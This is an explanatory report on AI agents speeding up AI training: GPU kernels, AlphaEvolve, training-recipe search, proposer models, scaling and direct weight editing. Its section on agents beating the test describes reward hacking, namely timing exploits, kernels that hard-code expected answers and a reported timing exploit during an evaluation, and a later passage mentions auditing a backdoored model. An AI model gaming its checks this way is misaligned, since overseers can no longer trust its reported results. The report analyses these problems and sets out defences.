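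One of the *OpEvo* examples multiplies a 512 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. This could be half of a feed-forward step for 512 tokens in a transformer of width 1,024, since 4,096 is four times the width, the same ratio as in *microgpt*. Suppose the kernel computes the output in square tiles of side *T*. If the matrices have shapes *N* × *K* and *K* × *M*, it has to load this many numbers from slow memory:

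$$\text{numbers loaded} = \frac{2NKM}{T}$$

With tiles of side 64 that is about 67 million numbers, and with tiles of side 128 about 34 million. Larger tiles therefore look better, but there are fewer of them to share out. An NVIDIA H100 processor has 132 units that can each work on a tile, and the older A100 has 108. If each unit handles one tile at a time, the work divides as follows:

| Output | Tile side | Tiles | On an H100 | On an A100 |
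|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 4,096 | 128 | 128 | One round, 4 units idle | Two rounds, with only 20 tiles in the second |
| 512 × 1,024 | 128 | 32 | One round, 100 units idle | One round, 76 units idle |
| 512 × 1,024 | 64 | 128 | One round, 4 units idle | Two rounds, with only 20 tiles in the second |

A tile size that suits the wide output on an H100 leaves most of the chip idle on the narrow output, and it suits the A100 badly for both. Real kernels involve more choices, including the number format and whether to combine several operations so that intermediate results never go back to slow memory. The best choice for each depends on the layer sizes and the chip.

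This makes kernels the clearest case in which an agent needs details of the architecture. But it needs the shapes of the model that the code will train. If the successor is wider than the present model, the agent needs the successor's width rather than its own.

The agent can also get the right shapes without a special disclosure, by reading the code or recording them during a run. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *FastKernels* to build a benchmark from 47 published architectures. They copied layer sizes and number formats from each model's configuration file, then ran the models on real requests and recorded every kernel call. For their default set of models, the 12.4 million calls included about 87,700 distinct cases.

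### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google has used its Gemini models to speed up Gemini's training. It did this with AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many versions of a program instead of improving a single one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early.

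According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system used the faster Gemini Flash to try many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to suggest better ones.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system of the same name sped up Gemini's training by improving the rule that chooses tile sizes for an important matrix multiplication kernel on Google's TPU chips. Engineers usually either search for the best tiles again whenever the input shape changes, which interrupts their work, or write a general rule by hand, which takes a long time. The researchers collected real input shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve search for a better rule on half of them, and tested the result on the other half. On average, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

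The announcement gives the same two figures, but it reports that weeks of expert effort were reduced to days of automated experiments, while the paper reports a reduction from several months to days. In both accounts, engineering time fell by a much larger proportion than training time.

AlphaEvolve needed the shapes from Gemini, but there is no sign that it mattered that Gemini was working on its own kernel. Novikov and colleagues did not compare Gemini with an equally able model from another company that had the same shapes and evaluator. They did find that removing problem-specific context from the prompts made results worse, but they tested this on two mathematical problems, not on kernels.

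Google's results for other organisations suggest that general skill explains most of the benefit. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while also improving the model. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to make the training and use of its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. These gains are far larger than Gemini's 1%, most likely because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code thoroughly. However, Google chose which customer results to publish, and Klarna's improvement in model quality means that its changes did more than speed up the code.

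The update describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design, but it gives no newer figure for Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### From a faster part to a faster run

A 23% improvement became 1% because the kernel took up only a small part of the run. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the relation. If a part of the program takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

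$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose an agent makes 30% of a run 52 times as fast. The other 70% takes as long as before, and the 30% shrinks to about 0.6%, so the run takes 70.6% of its original time and is 1.42 times as fast. If that part took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 1.43. The table gives the speed-up of the whole run for other cases:

| Share of the run affected | Part 1.23 times as fast | Part 4 times as fast | Part 52 times as fast | Part takes no time |
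|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.13 | 1.82 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 3.08 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

The law can also be used to estimate the kernel's share of training time from the overall saving. Google's figures imply that the new rule saved 1% of the original training time, so *p*(1 − 1/*s*) = 0.01. With *s* = 1.23, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of training time. In an interview in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov said instead that the running time itself improved by 23%, which would make the share 4.3%.

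The rounding of the 1% figure matters more. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel took between 2.7% and 8% of the time on the paper's reading. The calculation also assumes that the kernel didn't run at the same time as other work, and that the average over test shapes matches the mix in a real run. A fair estimate of the kernel's share is about 5%, so no further improvement to it could have saved much more than that.

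A saving of 1% is still worth having in a large run. In a run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, it is equivalent to one day's use of all the chips. To double the run's speed, an agent would have to find many such improvements in different parts of the code, each with less waste than the code in Anthropic's test.

### What the newer benchmarks measure

Models have become much better at writing kernels. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared agents with human experts on the seven research engineering tasks in its benchmark RE-Bench, one of which was to write a fast kernel. The agents did better with two hours per task, but the experts did slightly better with eight. When KernelBench appeared in 2025, the leading models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of its tasks. In a comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), CUDA-L1, a system trained by reinforcement learning to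 write kernels, beat PyTorch on 98% of KernelBench's middle-level tasks on an A100 and was 3.55 times as fast on average.

Much of this apparent advantage comes from a slow baseline. The usual KernelBench comparison runs PyTorch without TF32, a slightly less precise number format that lets NVIDIA's chips multiply matrices faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) turned TF32 on for PyTorch and added hidden tests of correctness. The average speed of the kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. No model in the study beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. In addition, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did, which could prevent a large model from fitting on the chip.

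*FastKernels* has a harder baseline, the kernels that engineers already use to run models for customers. Oliaro and colleagues gave five agents a total of 6,900 hours to improve on them. Four of the agents wrote kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average when tested alone. The researchers then put the winning kernels into 11 complete models:

- Only 22 of 110 attempts to install a set of kernels unchanged ran correctly.
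- After the researchers removed the kernels that failed, the complete models ran at 0.96 to 1.25 times their original speed.
- The largest gains were in models where the new kernels had taken up most of the running time, such as the image model YOLOv10, at up to 2.2 times. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

Amdahl's law explains part of this loss. Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the software that compiles the full model, or from shapes that the isolated tests never covered. An agent with an incomplete list of shapes can therefore write a kernel that is fast and correct in every test but crashes in use.

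The harness also made a large difference. The best system, KDA, used the same Claude model as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code but added planning and review. Claude Code matched or beat KDA on isolated kernels, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only 6.

These measurements are of running a trained model, while training also requires computing how to adjust the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers during training, so speeding up generation shortens that part of training.

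*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also drew its tasks from kernels in real use, weighted them by importance, and scored speed against the hardware's theoretical limit. The best of six leading coding agents scored 0.107. The researchers then built an agent that relies on detailed profiling, and its kernels outperformed some hand-tuned ones, so the low score seems to reflect how the agents worked as well as the limits of their models.

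Speed-runs test a complete training program instead of separate kernels. In the NanoGPT speed-run, which started from Karpathy's code, participants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as they can on eight graphics processors. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 19 improvements that people had already found. The agents work either without hints or with hints in the form of pseudocode, a description or a short paper. Researchers could adapt these graded hints to vary how much a model knows about its own design.

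*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (September 2026) reported an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same speed-run. The agent proposes changes and gives its reasons, and a separate leading model writes the code. The new training method led to a lower loss in the same time than ordinary reinforcement learning. This result compares two ways to train an agent and doesn't measure the agent against the human record. Speed-runs also reward changes to what the model learns, which belong to the architecture and recipe, so a faster time is not always due to faster code.

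### When the agent beats the test instead

An agent that optimises a measured time may lower the measurement without making the code faster, which researchers call reward hacking. Timing tests are often vulnerable to this because a graphics processor runs separately from the program that sends it instructions. If the program stops the clock as soon as it has sent the instructions, the measured time will be very short even though the processor is still working.

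*LLM4LLM* describes kernels that contain the expected answers to fixed tests, and others that skip the intended computation. The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* caught a few kernels that relied on regularities in the test inputs. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* describes a "correctness illusion", in which agents apparently passed the checks by falling back on existing code instead of writing the requested kernel.

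The problem has also appeared in Anthropic's own test. *Claude Mythos Preview* lists two new kinds of reward hacking by the model during evaluations, including a timing exploit in the LLM training task. Anthropic's article on the 52-fold speed-up doesn't mention the exploit. The comparison with earlier models holds only if Anthropic left out any runs that used it, which the company would have had good reason to do if it had already identified the exploit.

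Knowing the architecture makes it harder to distinguish a shortcut from a good optimisation. A kernel that works only for a width of 1,024 is legitimate if every layer has that width, but one that works only because the test inputs are random numbers with an average of zero will fail in training, where the inputs are different. Both kernels give up generality for speed, and both will pass a test that uses only one shape and one kind of input.

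Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the timer and the test inputs out of the agent's reach and testing each change inside the complete model. Oliaro and colleagues first ran the original software twice to see how much its output varied between runs, then used that variation as the standard for new kernels. Some sets of kernels had passed every separate check but ruined the complete model's output. In one case, an image generator produced only textures.

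For its tiling rule, Google avoided most of this problem by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The rule decides how to divide the multiplication but not what to multiply, so a bad rule can slow training but can't make its results wrong. Engineers can't restrict every task this tightly. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for an attention kernel and made it about 32% faster, Google checked each version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final one was correct for all possible inputs.

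## Proposing better architectures and training recipes

Changing the architecture or the training recipe alters what the network learns, so an agent that proposes such changes needs a training run to test whether each one helps. A faster kernel, by contrast, shortens training but leaves the trained model much the same.

### The loop in its simplest form

Karpathy (2026) published *autoresearch*, a very small version of this process with three files that matter. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the whole model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which only the human edits.

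The agent edits the second file, trains a small language model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and compares the validation loss with the best result so far. It keeps the change if the loss is lower and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

The loss is in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p_i}{B \ln 2}$$

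Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token of the validation text, and *B* is the length of that text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes it fair to compare models that split text differently.

Because training time is fixed at five minutes, a change can improve the result either by helping the model learn more from each step or by making the code run more steps in that time. The best design therefore depends on the chip, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. The short runs also favour changes that help early in training.

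### What autoresearch found

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

Karpathy's own records confirm the gain. *nanochat* is his program for building a small chatbot from start to finish. Entrants in its public contest use eight H100 processors to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and its changes carried over to one with 24. Training time fell 10.9%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

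The number of accepted changes is less certain. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, gives 276 experiments and 29 kept changes for a run that was still in progress. The figure of 20 may count only the changes that survived a second check.

Most of the saving seems to have come from the model learning more from each token, not from faster code. The new 24-layer model trained on 8.7 tokens per weight, while the previous record run used 9.5. If the model's size stayed the same, that alone would cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.85.

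The previous record came from a change of dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That 27% saving is more than twice what the agent's 20 changes saved together. A contributor had suggested the new dataset after several of Karpathy's attempts at a swap had failed. An agent in the public version of *autoresearch* couldn't have found this improvement, because the data are in the file that it isn't allowed to change.

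When an agent makes hundreds of attempts, some may succeed by luck. Karpathy trained the model with the new dataset seven times with identical settings, and three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. Validation loss varies less, but an agent that tried 700 worthless changes and kept each one that came out ahead by two standard deviations would still keep about 16 by chance. Karpathy repeated the final 24-layer run five times, so the gain as a whole is very unlikely to be luck, though some of the 20 changes may contribute nothing.

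Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods companies have used for years to search automatically for good settings and architectures. Kahn explains that AutoML usually picks its next attempt by random variation or an evolutionary algorithm, while a language model can read papers, form a hypothesis and write new code. Karpathy called the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison".

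However, he conceded on Hacker News that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to something like tuning settings. A critic there replied that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next setting, would have found most of the same changes much faster. Someone could settle this by giving both methods the same number of runs on the same starting code.

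The agent is a commercial model such as Claude. It works on a different, far smaller network whose full design is in the file it edits, so the agent's own architecture plays no part.

### Tuning and invention

Tuning can produce large gains. METR (2026) classified all 77 records in the NanoGPT speed-run up to March 2026. By then, contestants had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speed-run for only 1.6.

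Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a person. For example, one agent combined several operations in a kernel, and another raised the lowest learning rate and began training on shorter texts. The second agent also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a problem people had missed for months.

METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent human records were not very different. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents, so the four successes are weak evidence about the agents' limits.

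The AI company Prime Intellect released about 10,000 run logs from agents working on a newer track of the contest that fixes the model, data and architecture. The agents were very good at searching for optimisers, sweeping through settings and combining known methods. They struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings.

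*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests more directly whether agents will change how a model learns. In each of its ten research projects, the agent has to improve an existing training algorithm. It gets four hours to write code and twelve to run it, and a hidden test scores the result. The existing algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible result scores 1.0. Six systems in 29 configurations averaged 0.166, and the best system reached 0.250, a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm's score to the best possible score.

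Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, the 141 that kept the same learning method averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed it averaged 0.226. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the difference may be because models that think longer also write better code, but not changing the learning method clearly limited many agents' scores.

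A high score on such a benchmark may also reflect a change that suits only one task. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares existing benchmarks and lists *AI4AI-Bench* and another 2026 benchmark, *RSIBench-Data*, as analysing what agents changed but not testing whether gains carry over to harder or different tasks.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) makes the boldest claim about inventing architectures. It reports that ASI-Arch, a system of agents, ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours to look for new forms of linear attention, which are substitutes for ordinary attention that need less compute. The system found 106 designs that the paper calls state of the art.

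They also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs rose steadily with computing time. But an agent with a constant success rate would produce the same rise without getting better at research. The count of 106 designs is also hard to interpret, because many of them may be variations on a few ideas and because the tests used models with at most a few hundred million weights.

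### Training a model to make better proposals

If agents can implement changes but often choose poor ones, a developer could train a model specifically to choose. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, an October 2026 study from Amazon and four universities, does this with three language models:

- The proposer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small language model, its current recipe and some earlier results, then proposes a change.
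- The builder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, turns the proposal into working code. It may not improve the idea, and it has to decline if it would need to guess a value.
- The predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, estimates how much the change would help. Its weights stay fixed, but its prompt contains results of real experiments.

The gain from a proposal is *g* = *b* − *ℓ*, where *b* is the validation loss with the original recipe and *ℓ* is the loss after the change. A negative gain means the change raised the loss. The proposer writes eight proposals for each situation, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

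Real training runs would be far too expensive for this. With 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, the researchers would have to test 25,600 proposals. Training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200 processor. If every run were that large, which is the size of one of the study's largest test cases, the total would be about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The 300 experiments in the researchers' main comparison averaged about 14 GPU-hours each. At that average, the total would be about 360,000 GPU-hours and cost about $5 million.

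The predictor replaces nearly all of those runs. The researchers began with 100 real results in its prompt and used its estimates as the proposer's reward. The proposer could learn to write whatever the predictor overrates, so they paused training three times to run the highest-rated proposals for real, about a hundred in all, and added the results to the predictor's prompt. The whole procedure took 200 real runs and cost about $56,000, including training the proposer.

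The corrections had a large effect on the proposals. For *nanochat* models, the predictor at first overrated a change to the number of tokens per optimiser step. Without corrections, the share of proposals that included this change grew from 30% to 79%. With corrections, the researchers tested the change seven times in the first round, and it made the model worse in five of those tests. Its share fell to 8%.

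In a longer run without corrections, the predictor eventually ranked only 37% of pairs of proposals correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. With corrections, it ranked 61% correctly. Testing randomly chosen proposals worked much less well than testing the highest-rated ones.

The researchers then tested each proposer on ten held-out tasks, which combined model sizes and training budgets that had not occurred in training. Seven tasks involved autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and three involved diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. The researchers carried out a real training run for every valid proposal.

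| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Harmful proposals | Diffusion: average gain | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

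The gains for autoregressive models are in thousandths of a bit per byte. The original losses are between 0.81 and 1.38 bits per byte, so an average gain of 17.06 lowers the loss by about 0.017, or 1.3%. The gains for diffusion models are in hundredths of a nat per token (a nat is the equivalent of a bit when using natural logarithms), so the two columns of gains can't be compared.

Training clearly improved Qwen3.8-27B, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol on autoregressive models is narrower than the averages suggest. In just 52% of the situations, the trained proposer did better than GPT-6 Sol with records. About four-fifths of its total gain came from small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which made up a fifth of the situations. On *nanochat*, which Karpathy and his contributors had already tuned heavily, its average proposal made the model slightly worse, and no proposer improved it by more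 than a tiny amount. As with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room the starting point leaves for improvement.

### What records of past experiments add

The rows with 300 records are the closest evidence so far on the value of disclosing a developer's experiments. Every proposer in the table already had the target model's description, its recipe and some earlier results on the same task. The 300 records added the results of changes to related models, mostly from the same families but with other sizes or training budgets. None of the records concerns the design of Qwen3.8-27B or GPT-6 Sol, so the comparison measures the value of experimental history, not self-knowledge.

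On autoregressive models, the records raised Qwen3.8-27B's average gain from −7.94 to 4.04. They left GPT-6 Sol's average about the same, though its share of harmful proposals fell from 52.5% to 29.6%. The results for each family explain how both can be true:

| Family | Situations | Qwen3.8-27B: without → with records | GPT-6 Sol: without → with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.72 → −3.58 | 5.54 → −1.16 |
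| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.53 → 31.27 | 20.19 → 29.76 |
| *nanochat* | 17 | −11.28 → −2.24 | −1.40 → 0.74 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.12 → 4.60 | 5.85 → 16.56 |

The records helped GPT-6 Sol with three families and hurt it with OLMo-3, which supplies nearly half of the situations. If each family counted equally, its average would rise from about 7.5 to 11.5. Neither average is precise, because there are only seven autoregressive tasks. The finding of "about the same" also partly reflects how many situations the researchers drew from each task.

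The benefit also depends on which models the records describe. In a separate test, the researchers asked for improvements to Qwen3 models but withheld every record about that family. Qwen3.8-27B's average gain fell from 31.27 to 2.97, slightly below the 3.53 it achieved with no records. GPT-6 Sol's average gain fell from 29.76 to 21.63. Most of the benefit for Qwen3 therefore came from records about closely related models.

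Qwen3.8-27B gained more than GPT-6 Sol from the records on Qwen3 models, but this is not evidence of self-knowledge. Its layers are designed differently from those of the small Qwen3 models, and it gained more in all four model families because it was the weaker proposer and had more to learn.

A small set of records can do harm. With 100, 150 or 200 records, GPT-6 Sol's average gain on autoregressive models was slightly negative, and it recovered only with 300. One likely reason is that a few results can lead to false analogies. One of the random tests used to correct the predictor showed that a replacement for local attention improved an OLMo-3 model by 1.4%. The predictor then began to reward this replacement, which grew to 53% of the proposals for held-out OLMo-3 models and made those models considerably worse.

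Putting the records in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on them. On autoregressive models, Qwen3.8-27B did worse after fine-tuning on the past proposals than with no records, and worse still after fine-tuning on only the successful ones. On diffusion models, fine-tuning helped slightly, but much less than records in the prompt did. Copying proposals that had worked elsewhere apparently taught Qwen little about when they work, which matters in many of the recorded cases. For example, a change to how the learning rate falls at the end of training had helped in all 15 earlier runs on OLMo-3 models, but in only 1 of 8 on Marin models, whose original schedule already brought the rate close to zero.

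### From small models to large ones

All of these agents work on small models, and the main objection to their results is that changes that help a small model often fail on a large one. The largest held-out model in the proposer study has 486 million weights, while the proposer has 27 billion.

In Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the changes from *autoresearch* carried over from 12 layers to 24, but an earlier batch size setting did not carry over to a deeper model. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the number of tokens per optimiser step, on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model worked better with twice as many. He replaced the fixed number with a rule that calculates it from the depth. *nanochat* now accepts only changes that work at every depth.

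In *nanochat* the width grows with the depth, so going from 12 to 24 layers gives the layers about eight times as many weights. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion, training takes about 64 times as many operations. Even so, the first 24-layer record took only 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a leading company's large models, is about two million times as big, or three and a half more 64-fold increases.

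Small differences in how a change scales can add up over that distance. Let *r* be the factor by which a change reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss, and assume that it follows a simple power law:

$$r(C) = r_0 \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{k}$$

A change divides the computation needed by *r* = *r*₀(*C*/*C*₀)^*k*, where *C*₀ is the computation in the small test, *r*₀ is the saving measured there, *C* is the computation in the large run, and *k* describes how the saving changes with scale. Suppose one change has *r*₀ = 1.10 and *k* = −0.02, and another has *r*₀ = 1.00 and *k* = 0.05. In the small test, the first saves computation and the second makes no difference. In a run two million times as large, the first has *r* ≈ 0.82, so it wastes computation, while the second has *r* ≈ 2.07, so it roughly halves the computation needed. An agent that keeps whatever helps in a five-minute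 test would choose the first. These values of *k* are invented, but an agent that tests at only one size cannot measure the real ones.

METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. A search on small models would undervalue such ideas and could miss them.

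Small experiments do sometimes produce ideas that last. A person introduced the optimiser Muon in the third record of the NanoGPT speed-run, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in very large models. An agent that borrows an idea like this benefits from evidence people have already gathered at scale. The trained proposer in the October study did something similar. During training, the share of its OLMo-3 proposals that used a Muon-type optimiser rose from 7% to 78%, and on held-out models 93% of the proposals with this change helped. The proposer showed good judgement about where to apply a known idea, but it didn't invent the idea.

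Karpathy expects companies to have many agents tune small models, then promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. The agents would make the first stage cheap, but later stages would still be expensive. If each test costs 64 times as much as one at the previous stage, 700 tests at the first stage cost 700 units, 20 at the second cost 1,280, and 3 at the third cost 12,288. Most of the money goes to testing a few ideas, so choosing which ones to promote matters more than the number of ideas.

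No company seems to have published a clear case of an agent's change to an architecture or recipe that held up in a very large training run. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini was a faster kernel, and the best public example for a recipe is still *nanochat*'s step from 12 layers to 24. Companies may well have better examples, since they have good reason to keep successful recipes secret. Their records of the same change tested at several model sizes would be especially useful to an agent, which could use them to estimate *k* before anyone pays for the large run.

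## Editing weights directly, including the model's own

Weight editing means calculating new values for some of a trained network's weights and writing them in. Unlike a change to the training recipe, it needs no training run, so the changed network is ready to use at once.

Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. In its simplest form, one step of the optimiser is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

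where *θ* stands for the weights, *η* is the learning rate and ∇*L*(*θ*), the gradient, lists the slope of the loss for every weight. The developer supplies examples and an objective, and doesn't need to know what any particular weight does. Weight editing has no gradient to follow, so the editor has to decide which weights to change and by how much. An edit also leaves every matrix the same size, which means that it can't change the architecture, though knowing the architecture helps the editor decide where to look.

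Researchers have edited weights for years, for instance to change a single fact a model had learned, but they themselves chose where and how to edit. In November 2026, several groups let language models make those choices.

### The repair of a small Qwen model

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra read, repaired and wrote the weights of other networks, a practice they call weight-space programming. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, they released full logs, so other researchers could start checking the work immediately.

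The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million weights that often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) describes how Astra loaded the weights in Python, studied the model's answers to practice problems, and traced the repetition to one direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19. Astra then changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

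| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

The share of MATH-500 answers that the model finished rose by about 60 percentage points and its accuracy by about 40, so it didn't need to learn any mathematics to improve this much. Astra did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause in the weights that an edit could remove.

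Critics responded within days. Curtis Pyke found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply when sampling settings such as temperature change. Matthew Honnibal objected to the claim that Astra reads weights "natively", because only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone. Astra could use Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the Qwen repair it could also run the model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the best reading of the post was that Astra is surprisingly good at an older style of interpretability research. If he is right, the result is another example of general skill at AI research.

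### Writing and reading small networks

These criticisms come from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating the experiments on writing and reading weights, but not the Qwen repair. Most of their results come from one to five runs, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code.

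In the writing experiment, Astra has to produce all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. The MIT network had scored 517, and three new attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions that Goworek and colleagues invented, so it was not recalling a known network. The MIT post compared its network with one that scored only 25 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but this was probably a weak baseline. Other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, although their setup may differ.

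Astra seems to design a set of rules for the game and then translate them into weights. Only 815 of the weights in the MIT network are nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated that network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The approach works much worse when no short program solves the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97%.

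Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested the same skill on 20 unpublished games. When the architecture was fixed, the best model's networks solved 56% of the held-out episodes, while Python programs written by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100%. When Lehmann tried to improve the written networks with further training, the first update of a standard reinforcement learning method removed most of their success. On this evidence, a developer couldn't write a first draft of a successor's weights and rely on training to complete it.

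Reading weights is also less impressive than it first appears. In the replication, Astra named the right game for all 12 networks it saw. But the software engineer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn a network's first layer into a heatmap on which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze. He concluded that language models are not superhuman at identifying games this way. When Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own, Astra worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole.

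The group's auditing test gave a similar result. Astra saw the weights of two small language models, one of which had learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, but it never found the trigger phrase.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested weight editing more broadly, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The agent works in a closed environment without gradient descent or internet access. The software counts each time the agent runs the network, and on the reading tasks the agent isn't allowed to run it at all. Without these limits, an agent could try random edits until one worked.

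Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = G \cdot e^{-2.23 D} \cdot (1 - 0.1u) \cdot (1 - 0.1c)$$

*G* is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, *D* is the loss on unrelated abilities, and *u* and *c* are the shares of the edit and computing budgets that it used. Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers the score on an unrelated test by 10 points, and uses half of each budget. Its overall score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.43. Damage to other abilities therefore reduces the overall score much more than a large edit does.

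| Track | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

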